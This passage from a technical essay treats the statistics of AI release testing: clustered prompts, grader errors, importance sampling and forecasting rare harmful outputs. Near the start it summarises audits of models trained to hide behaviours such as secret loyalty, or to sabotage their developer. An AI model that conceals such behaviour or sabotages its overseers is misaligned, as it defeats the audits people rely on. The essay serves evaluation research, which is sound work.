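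In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI agent could identify a model's hidden behaviour. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. The agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what its hidden behaviour was. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model writes varied texts for the target to continue. Even if such an agent never raised a false alarm, a model with a hidden behaviour would still be 0.65 times as likely to pass the audit as a model without one using chat access, and 0.42 times as likely using the best tool.

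Detection rates varied widely around these averages. With chat access alone, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. The rates also depended on how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that learned it from example conversations and then underwent the more effective training against confessing. A developer does not know how a real hidden flaw would have arisen, so it cannot know which of these rates applies. *AuditBench* also gives no estimate of q0, because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

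In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers describe an agent that builds tests for a behaviour a researcher specifies. It distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Another agent, which has to discover the problem for itself, succeeded in 13% of runs when working alone and 42% when the researchers pooled many parallel runs.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a whole audit, including the human auditor. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. The auditor, who did not know which models were which, had two hours and the output of an automated agent that had generated about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average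 scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because thousands of other conversations obscured the clear signs of sabotage in individual ones.

Five models are too few to establish the detection and false-alarm rates. By the exact method, three detections out of three are consistent with a detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms out of two are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. If both rates were really that bad, a clean audit would not be reassuring. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than a model that hides its aims, or one that recognises the audit and behaves well until it ends.

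### Assumed rates and disputed priors

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research lab of a security company, and security companies may benefit if developers commission more testing. That is a reason to look closely at the assumptions that go into the formula. The affiliation cannot affect the formula itself. Kaur does not claim the mathematics is new, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

The assumed failure rates are the weakest of these. Kaur describes them as "defensible rather than authoritative", since developers publish few estimates. For a dangerous rate of 0.1%, lowering the acceptable rate from 0.05% to 0.01% reduces the number of clean cases needed from 9,204 to 5,115. For red teaming, q0 is especially hard to estimate, because testers would need reference models that they already know to be acceptable.

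People also disagree about priors, and a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose a favourable one. Medical regulators have begun to address this problem. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) reports that a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration treats the prior as information from before the study. The paper supports this description over calling the prior a subjective belief. When the prior contains no such information, the guidance still requires control of the false-approval rate.

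A developer can avoid arguing about a single prior by publishing the likelihood ratio and the result for a range of priors. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one. Then 5,000 clean cases are enough for someone who starts with a 10% chance of danger but not for someone who starts at 90%, and 2,000 are too few for either.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

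Software reliability researchers have developed a more formal method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the part of a prior that the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below 0.05%. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that choosing a complete prior for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusion depends heavily on them when the test produces few or no failures.

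They prove that, for a clean record, the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates, the goal (here 0.05%) and the limit (0.1%). If θ is the prior confidence that the model meets the goal, the confidence that it meets the limit after n clean cases is at least

θ(1 − p0)^n / [θ(1 − p0)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p1)^n]

This is the same calculation as Kaur's, with prior odds of (1 − θ)/θ. Comparing only two rates gives the most cautious answer consistent with a stated belief about the goal, even though it looks crude.

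How confident the developer can be after 2,000 clean cases depends on how much prior confidence in the 0.05% goal it can justify. If its prior confidence is 90%, those cases support at least 96% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and it does not need the extra 995 cases. If its prior confidence is 50%, they support only 73% confidence, and reaching 95% would take 5,885 clean cases in total. If its prior confidence is 10%, reaching 95% would take 10,276.

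In Zhao and colleagues' example, an assessor using a conventional calculation needs 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and one who is only 10% confident of that needs 476 million. This prior confidence could come from simulations, from checks on simple backup systems that stop the car, or from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks.

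An AI developer might want to rely on an earlier model's record in the same way, but even a small doubt that the new model is no worse greatly increases the testing it needs. In the car example, if an older version has driven the 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version still needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the older version did, because the assessor has no direct evidence that the new version meets the goal.

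Conservative priors can require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the claim that a program has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. A uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands to support this claim, while three conservative alternatives require between 39,000 and 47,000. They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The most conservative prior for a bound on the failure rate can be too optimistic for a prediction about the next 46 demands, so an assessor must redo the calculation for each claim.

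The records also have to distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), by the same researchers, examines a monitor that can either brake a car needlessly or miss a real danger. If the log only counts failures, even an analysis meant to be cautious can make the software look safer than the evidence warrants.

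A longer clean record can reduce confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model an assessor who is 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but has some doubt that the test results are independent. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the program fails less than once in 10,000 demands first rises and then falls. Confidence falls because a long clean record makes other explanations more plausible, such as every test case being too easy or a fault in the procedure that judges the outputs. If the program might be fault-free, confidence levels off instead of falling, but Salako and Zhao do not expect driving software built on machine learning to be fault-free.

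## Related test cases and grading errors

The 0.15% bound requires 2,000 independent prompts and a grader that never errs. Suppose the developer wrote 100 templates, such as a request for a forged prescription, and made 20 variants of each by changing the drug, the name and the tone. These related prompts provide less information than 2,000 independent ones. Their *effective sample size* is the number of independent prompts that would provide the same amount of information.

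### One hundred templates with twenty variants each

The *intra-cluster correlation*, r, is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same group, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. At r = 0 the prompts are independent, and at r = 1 all the variants of a template pass or fail together. When failures are rare, r is close to the probability that a second variant fails once the first has failed. With a failure rate of 0.1% and r = 0.1, one variant's failure raises the failure probability of each other variant of that template from 0.1% to about 10%.

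For groups of equal size m, grouping multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate by

1 + (m − 1)r

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.1, it is 2.9. Dividing 2,000 by 2.9 gives an effective sample size of about 690, and 690 clean cases give an upper bound of 0.43%. The developer could then rule out only rates above 4,300 harmful conversations a day, compared with 1,500 if the prompts were independent.

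This correction is rough, because the design effect describes how much the observed failure rate varies, while the bound for a clean test depends on the probability of seeing no failure at all. A beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly. It gives each template its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution whose average is the overall failure rate p. A correlation of 0.1 fixes the sum of the distribution's two parameters at 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. The probability that all 20 variants of one template pass is then the product of

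1 − 9p/(9 + i)

for i from 0 to 19. Raising this product to the power of 100, for the 100 templates, and setting the result to 5% gives a failure rate of 0.275%, or about 0.28%. That corresponds to nearly 1,090 independent cases.

The two figures differ because they use different averages of failures per template. In the beta-binomial model, a template with any failures has 1.84 on average. A failure picked at random comes from a template with 2.9 failures on average, because it is more likely to come from a template with many failures. The variance depends on this second average. A clean result depends only on how many templates have any failure, so the relevant average is 1.84, which gives 2,000 / 1.84, or about 1,090.

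| Correlation within a template | Effective size, by the design effect | Bound from that size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 1,681 | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 690 | 0.43% | 0.28% |
| 0.3 | 299 | 1.0% | 0.52% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

The beta-binomial figure also assumes that failure rates across templates follow a beta distribution. If the model is instead entirely safe on most templates and fails on about one variant in ten of the rest, the correlation is still 0.1, but the bound rises to 0.34%. If a tenth of all failures come from templates on which every variant fails, and the other failures each fall on a different template, the bound is only 0.17%. These are roughly the extremes for a correlation of 0.1, so the design effect's 0.43% is more cautious than necessary for a clean test. A developer who wants a simple calculation can safely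 use the design effect if the correlation is right.

Each new variant of a template adds less evidence than the last. By the design effect, one template can never count as more than 1/r independent cases, which is ten at a correlation of 0.1, and its first 20 variants already count as 6.9. With 100 templates, the developer's bound by this method can't fall below 0.30%, however many variants the staff write. To support the 0.1% limit with 20 variants per template, the developer would need 435 clean templates by the design effect, or 276 by the beta-binomial model.

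### Measuring the correlation

A test with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same. The developer has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the results of an older model that failed on some of the same templates. Without such evidence, the developer can treat each template as a single case. One hundred templates without a failure give an upper bound of 2.95% on the failure rate, which holds for any correlation within templates as long as the templates are independent of each other.

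When a test does produce failures or wrong answers, clustered standard errors take the correlation from the data. Social scientists developed the method for samples such as pupils grouped in schools, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to language models. A standard error is the typical distance between an observed average and the true one. The ordinary formula treats all n questions as independent. Miller's adds a term for pairs within the same group:

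clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers every such pair, in both orders. If a group's scores tend to lie on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary for general readers, recommends grouping by whatever the test's creators selected at random, such as a passage of text, which in the hypothetical developer's case is the template.

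Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same school mathematics problems in several languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the two standard errors, and it can be used to calculate an effective size and an approximate correlation.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Effective size | Approximate correlation |
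|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.3 |

The correlations for DROP and RACE-H are rough because their groups differ in size. All three tests measure ability, and refusals of harmful requests may be more or less correlated than answers to reading questions. Still, the developer's assumed correlation of 0.1 is at the low end of this range. At 0.3, the design effect would make its 2,000 prompts equivalent to about 300 independent ones.

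Clustered standard errors don't adequately account for related test cases when a release test has almost no failures. With no failures, both the ordinary standard error and the term that clustering adds are zero. With one failure, no group contains a second failure to pair with it, so the correction almost disappears even if cases from the same template are strongly correlated. The developer then needs the design effect or a beta-binomial model, with a correlation taken from another source.

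Since 2024, the practice has changed more than the formula. *evalci* (2026), a software library, calculates clustered standard errors directly from tables of test results, including results with several answers to the same question. According to its documentation, every routine in it is decades old. The larger change is in the analysis of small tests, where the normal approximation behind Miller's intervals is unreliable. A popular alternative is the bootstrap interval, which is calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed results. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with fewer than 100 cases and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow almost everywhere. For a single pass rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, as Bowyer and colleagues did.

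### More prompts or more answers

Instead of writing more prompts, the developer can ask the model to answer each prompt several times. Answers to one prompt form a group in the same way as variants of one template. What the extra answers are worth depends on where the variation comes from, and Miller splits the variance of the observed rate accordingly. With n independent prompts and K answers to each, it is

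(B + W/K) / n

B, the between-prompt variance, measures how much the *per-prompt failure probability* differs from prompt to prompt. This is the probability that the model fails when it answers a given prompt afresh. W, the within-prompt variance, measures how much the results vary when the model answers the same prompt again. More prompts reduce both parts of the variance, but more answers per prompt reduce only W/K, so they help little once W/K is much smaller than B.

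In Miller's example, the per-prompt probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes W twice as large as B. Collecting two answers per prompt instead of one then cuts the variance by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Failures in release tests are much rarer, and the value of repeating a prompt depends on how they are spread across prompts, even when the overall failure rate is the same. If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each prompt, B is zero, and a second answer to an old prompt is as informative as an answer to a new one. A model that always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest has the same failure rate, but W is zero, so repeated answers add no information and the developer can only find the bad prompts by trying more prompts.

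Cost matters too, since someone has to write and check a new prompt, while another answer takes only computing time and grading. For a fixed budget, survey statisticians choose the number of answers per prompt that minimises the variance:

K = √[(W/B) × (cost of a prompt / cost of an answer)]

If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.1, W is nine times B. If a new prompt costs 25 times as much as a graded answer, the best number of answers per prompt is 15. This gives the same precision as one answer per prompt at about a quarter of the cost. If the correlation is 0.5, the best number falls to five.

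Repeated answers are also the only way to measure how often an individual prompt fails, which matters when users can try again. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Some harmful answers appear only after thousands of samples, which calls for other methods.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, per-question probabilities that had been spread evenly between 0% and 100% all become either 0% or 100%. The within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance triples. The average can also shift. In a safety test, a prompt that produces harm 5% of the time at the normal setting might never do so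 at temperature zero.

For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Miller suggests reading the model's probability for each option directly, which removes W without changing the temperature. This does not work when someone has to read a free-form answer to judge whether it is harmful.

### Repeated sampling in practice

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) introduces APST, a test method that runs the same prompts repeatedly at several sampling temperatures and counts the failures. The name comes from accelerated stress testing in engineering, where testers use heat or vibration to make weak components fail sooner.

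Broadwater took about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public safety test, with five from each of 18 risk categories. The count is uncertain because Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes the same design with about 225 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B answered them. A conventional test used three answers per prompt at temperature zero. The deeper test used 100 answers at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

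In the conventional test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 0.978. When each model answered each prompt 100 times at the same temperature, 7.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers and 19.5% of Gemma's counted as failures. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences in reliability.

The number of answers cannot explain most of this gap. Three answers and 100 answers to the same prompts should give about the same average, because more answers only make the average more precise. The scoring explains part of the difference, because the conventional test gives half credit for an answer that neither explicitly refuses a harmful request nor gives harmful guidance. But with that half credit, Gemma's answers in the deeper test would still average 0.88, too far below 0.978 to be chance. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading.

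APST gives better evidence about which prompts are unreliable because it collects more answers to each one. For every model, the share of prompts without any failure was lower in the deeper test. This is expected because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of no failures in three answers but only a 37% chance in 100.

Collecting more answers per prompt is also cheap. Broadwater estimates that testing 225 prompts, including grading by a language model, costs about $0.06 with three answers per prompt and $0.95 with 50. The estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, and Broadwater suggests stopping when further answers no longer change them much. By then, variation between answers to the same prompt adds little error, but the estimate can still be wrong because it is based on only 90 prompts. If every prompt either always or never failed, Gemma's 19.5% failure rate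 would have a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Treating its 9,000 answers as independent would wrongly give 0.4 points. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater avoided this mistake by resampling whole prompts to calculate the margins of error.

Temperature had no consistent effect on the failure rate. In a preliminary run with Gemma, the rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main test, GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8. Developers therefore cannot assume that temperature zero is safest or that raising the temperature will expose more failures, and they should test at the temperature users will get.

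A report must also make clear whether it counts prompts or answers. Kaur's interval for Claude 2, based on four harmful responses to 328 prompts, treats each prompt as one trial. If Anthropic's testers sampled five answers per prompt and flagged a prompt when any of the five was harmful, the four flagged prompts could contain between four and 20 harmful answers out of 1,640. The failure rate per answer would then be between 0.24% and 1.2%, and readers could calculate it exactly only if the developer published the number of answers per prompt and the total number of harmful answers.

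### What a grader's mistakes do to the count

Anthropic scored Claude 2's answers with an automated test and regularly checked the results by hand. Any such grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its *miss rate* is the share of real failures that it passes, and its *false-flag rate* is the share of acceptable answers that it marks as failures. The rate that the developer observes is then

observed rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate

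Suppose the grader catches 80% of failures and never flags an acceptable answer. A test of 2,000 independent prompts with no flagged failures shows that the rate of flagged failures is below 0.15%, so the true failure rate is below 0.15%/0.8, or about 0.19%. If the developer used the 100 templates instead and the grader missed every failure from one template in five, the beta-binomial bound would rise from 0.28% to 0.34%.

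False flags have a larger effect on the count because nearly all the answers are acceptable. At a false-flag rate of 0.5%, the grader would mark about ten of 2,000 acceptable answers as failures, so even a perfectly safe model would almost never pass a zero-failure test. The false-flag rate would have to be below about 0.035% for such a model to have an even chance of passing.

The developer could rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

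true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-flag rate)

If the grader flagged 12 of the 2,000 answers, this would give 0.13%. But the number of flags varies by chance, and the approximate 95% interval for the true rate runs from below zero to 0.55%, even if the developer knows both error rates exactly. It is better to have people read the 12 flagged answers and decide which are real failures. Failures the grader missed are harder to find because they are among the other 1,988 answers.

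To measure the miss rate, the developer needs answers it already knows are failures. It could collect 50 harmful answers from a model without safeguards and mix them into the grader's work. If the grader catches 40 of them, the best estimate of its catch rate is the 80% used above, but 50 answers are a small sample. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the grader and 2.5% for the model. The catch rate could then be as low as 66%, and the bound for the 2,000 clean prompts rises from 0.19% to 0.28%, mostly because the grader's catch rate isn't known precisely.

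This calculation also assumes that the grader catches the tested model's failures as often as the planted ones. Blatant answers from an unsafe model may be easier to spot than a safer model's rare lapses, such as a single dangerous detail in an otherwise careful reply.

The grading rule can matter as much as the grader's accuracy. In Broadwater's test at temperature zero, counting only harmful answers as failures gave Gemma a failure rate of 5.4% and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%. Also counting answers that failed to refuse raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Including incoherent answers left Gemma at 19.5% but raised GPT-OSS-20B to 7.8%. Gemma's rate was between 2.5 and 11 times as high as GPT-OSS-20B's, depending on which answers counted as failures.

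Broadwater used GPT-4o mini to grade 72,620 answers and checked 100 of its decisions by hand. Even if all 100 had been correct, the grading error rate could still have been as high as 3%, more than twice GPT-OSS-20B's rate of harmful answers.

### Correcting a language-model grader with human labels

When failures are more common, the developer can correct for the grader's errors with a random sample of answers that people have also labelled. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the grader's average over all the answers and adds the sample average of the human label minus the grader's label.

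Suppose a grader flags 160 of 2,000 answers, or 8%, as failures. People then check a random 200 of the answers and find 12 failures, or 6%. The grader had flagged 16 of those 200, including ten of the 12 failures and six acceptable answers, so it overstated the failure rate in the sample by two percentage points. Subtracting those two points from the original 8% gives a corrected estimate of 6%.

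The correction adds uncertainty because it rests on only 200 answers. The grader's 8% has an apparent standard error of 0.6 points, but the corrected 6% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, slightly smaller than the 1.7 points from the human labels alone. As Arawjo warns, subtracting the two points but keeping the old margin of error would make the result look much more precise than it is.

A refined version gives the grader less weight when it agrees poorly with people. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

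effective human labels = h / [1 − ρ²(1 − h/N)]

Here h is the number of human labels, N is the number of answers the grader scored, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.49, so the 2,000 grades and 200 human labels together are worth about 360 human labels.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies this correction to averages and to nine common statistical tests. Arawjo simulated equally good groups that a biased grader scored differently. Tests on the uncorrected scores often found a difference between the groups, while the corrected tests kept the rate of such false findings close to the intended 5%.

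False findings occurred even when the grader agreed closely with humans. For ratings on a scale, they were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a small, consistent bias looks statistically significant when the grader has little random error. For yes-or-no grades, higher agreement reduced false findings, but a strongly biased grader still produced them about 37% of the time at a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81.

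Arawjo also tested the method on 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had given the topics about equal scores. Six language models graded the essays, and their average agreed reasonably well with the human scores (kappa = 0.66). But the uncorrected scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), which disappeared after correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random choices of essays, the main test found a false difference 5% of the time. An uncorrected grader that prefers a new model's style could similarly mislead a developer into seeing a false difference between models.

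The correction works only if the developer chooses the answers for human labelling at random and adjusts the grader's instructions on separate data. If the instructions are adjusted on the labelled sample, the grader will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and evalstats reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. The grader becomes worth using at a ρ² of about 0.4, and below 0.2 it adds almost nothing to the human labels.

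When a release test has a failure limit of 0.1%, even a grader with high overall accuracy can add little to the human labels. Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable answers. If the model fails 0.1% of the time, the grader is right about 99.5% of answers, but about 86% of its flags are false, and ρ², the squared correlation between its grades and human labels, is only about 0.11. By Arawjo's formula, 200 human labels plus 2,000 of its grades would be about as informative as 220 human labels alone.

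A random sample of 200 answers from such a model would most likely contain no failures. If the grader also flagged none of them, it would agree with every human label, and prediction-powered inference would treat it as perfect. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to the labelled sample, one that the grader wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes. The human labels alone would still support only an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. When failures are this rare, it is more useful for people to read every flagged answer and test the grader on known failures.

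## Estimating failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test

The precision of an ordinary failure-rate estimate depends on how many failures the testers collect. With 100 failures, the standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that collecting 100 failures takes about ten million cases at a failure rate of 0.001%. The hypothetical model would need ten days of its normal capacity to answer them. Showing only that the rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 failure-free cases.

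Researchers have reduced the amount of testing needed by sampling inputs where failures are common, by projecting from the worst prompts in a small test, and by testing a long task one step at a time. These methods all rely on assumptions in place of samples, and none gives information about a kind of failure that the chosen inputs never trigger.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the developer wants to know how often its model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, and the true probability is 0.01%. If the developer sampled 500 answers in the ordinary way, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

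In importance sampling, the developer draws the answers from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, so the developer can calculate how likely the original model and the copy each were to write a given harmful answer. The first probability divided by the second is the answer's weight. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the number of answers drawn:

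estimate = (1/k) × Σ h_i × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here k is the number of answers from the copy, h_i is 1 if answer x_i is harmful and 0 if not, and p and q are the probabilities of that answer under the original and the copy.

Suppose only two harmful answers are possible. The original model produces one with probability 0.006% and the other with probability 0.004%, while the copy produces each 10% of the time. Dividing the original's probabilities by the copy's gives weights of 0.0006 and 0.0004. If 500 answers from the copy include 50 of each, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.01%, the true probability of a harmful answer. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.2 million answers to match that precision.

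In practice, the savings are much smaller. An answer may run to hundreds of words, and its weight is the product of a ratio for each word, so weights vary enormously and a few answers can make up most of the sum. Modifying the copy more heavily produces more failures, but many of them are answers the original would almost never write, so they get tiny weights and add little information.

A worse problem arises if the copy rarely produces one of the original's failures. Suppose the original also writes a third harmful answer with probability 0.01%, which doubles its true failure probability to 0.02%, but the copy writes that answer only once in 100,000 times. In 99.5% of runs, the third answer does not appear among the 500, and the estimate is about 0.01% with the same small standard error. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate above 2%. The average over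 many runs is correct, but almost every run gives about half the true probability, and the error can't be detected from that run's data.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried the method on five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To measure how much an ordinary test misses, they first gave each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any trick to get around its safeguards, and recorded its most likely answer to each. Then they drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.0 and counted the requests with at least one harmful answer.

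| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request once whether it drew one harmful answer or thousands, so it does not show failure rates. It does show that one harmless answer to a request is weak evidence that the next 10,000 will all be harmless. The number of answers sampled can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests beyond about 1,000 answers per request.

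This kind of count is very sensitive to false flags, because a language model graded all the answers and one mistake in 10,000 is enough to mark a request. If the grader wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 50,000, it would mark about 18% of requests even if every answer were acceptable, which is enough to account for Olmo's entire result. The same error rate could not explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, which must mostly reflect harmful answers unless the grader makes far more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

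Angell and colleagues then estimated each request's failure probability from 1,000 answers by a modified copy of the model. For most requests, this estimate agreed with the one from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 samples. It also did at least as well as ordinary sampling when two of the models were tested for flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

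The evidence that the estimates are accurate extends only to failure rates of about one in 10,000. Even at a probability of 0.1%, 10,000 ordinary answers give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the benchmark itself is imprecise. The researchers left requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 out of the comparison, because they had no benchmark for them. They still report some far smaller estimates, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. Nobody can check such a number by ordinary sampling, and it could be much too low if the copy rarely wrote the right kind of harmful answer.

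Small changes in a request's wording matter as much as the number of answers sampled. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated failure probability from about one in a million to 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates somewhat exaggerates such increases, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers more quickly.

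For the hypothetical developer, importance sampling could replace 2,000 clean results with 2,000 estimated failure probabilities. These would reveal many prompts that each fail once in 10,000 answers. They would not improve the 0.15% bound if failures come from a few prompts that always fail, since only testing new prompts can reveal those. The method also requires the model's answer probabilities, which the developer has but a bank using the model through an API usually does not.

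*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee for a single prompt. Its algorithm explores possible continuations of an answer, starting with those most likely to turn harmful, and calculates a proven lower bound on the probability of harm. The bound can be useful even when that probability is extremely small. A developer could use it to block a release but not to justify one, because a low value may only mean that the search missed the harmful answers.

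### Searching for the inputs that fail

Importance sampling also works on prompts. Kim and colleagues created about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. The three models they tested solved most of the problems almost perfectly, and the remaining errors clustered on a few values. In a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which 2/7 of the balls were blue.

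Their algorithm starts by filling the blanks at random. Over ten rounds, it raises the probability of the values that appear in failed versions. It then samples from this learned distribution and weights each failed version by its probability under random filling divided by its probability under the learned distribution. The algorithm mixes in at least 10% plain random filling, so no weight can exceed 10. This cap limits how badly a neglected group of inputs can distort the estimate.

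The largest saving was an exceptional 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. With the 10% mixture and the strictest definition of failure for each model, the median saving across 17 model-problem pairs was less than fivefold, and one pair showed no saving.

That definition of failure also limits what the result means for safety. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only if the most common of up to 24 answers to the same version was wrong. This voting removes occasional slips and leaves the model's consistent errors, which are easier to locate. Occasional slips matter in a safety test because a user receives only one answer. The researchers expect the method to work less well without voting.

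The researchers also had to find some failures before the algorithm could learn anything. At a failure rate of 0.001%, ten rounds of 1,000 random cases would contain no failure 90% of the time. The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, but the paper gives precise estimates only for failure rates of roughly 0.01% and above. When a model made no errors in a million cases, the researchers used the ordinary exact bound instead, which put the upper end of a 99% interval at 0.00053%.

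Even so, comparing the models is useful. On one problem, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time and gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time. A test with a few hundred cases could not have detected this difference.

The hypothetical developer's 100 templates also have blanks for the drug, the name and the tone. The developer could search for combinations of these that cause failures, and fix those failures before release. The resulting failure rate would still apply only to requests that fit one of the 100 templates, and real users write many that don't.

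### Projecting from the worst prompts

A million conversations a day will include prompts more likely to cause a failure than any in the developer's test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict how much more likely. They first measure the failure probability of every prompt in a small test, including prompts that never produced a visible failure. They then use the ten highest probabilities to project the highest probability in a much larger set.

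Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. In a set of n prompts, the worst one should have a failure probability of roughly Q(n). To make the projection, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, s = −ln(ln(1/p)), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls along a straight line. Since a share of 1/n lies above the score that corresponds to Q(n), the line is

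ln(1/n) = a × s + b

with a negative slope a. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten highest scores gives a and b. Solving for Q(n) gives a power law:

ln(1/Q(n)) = C × n^(−c), where c = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

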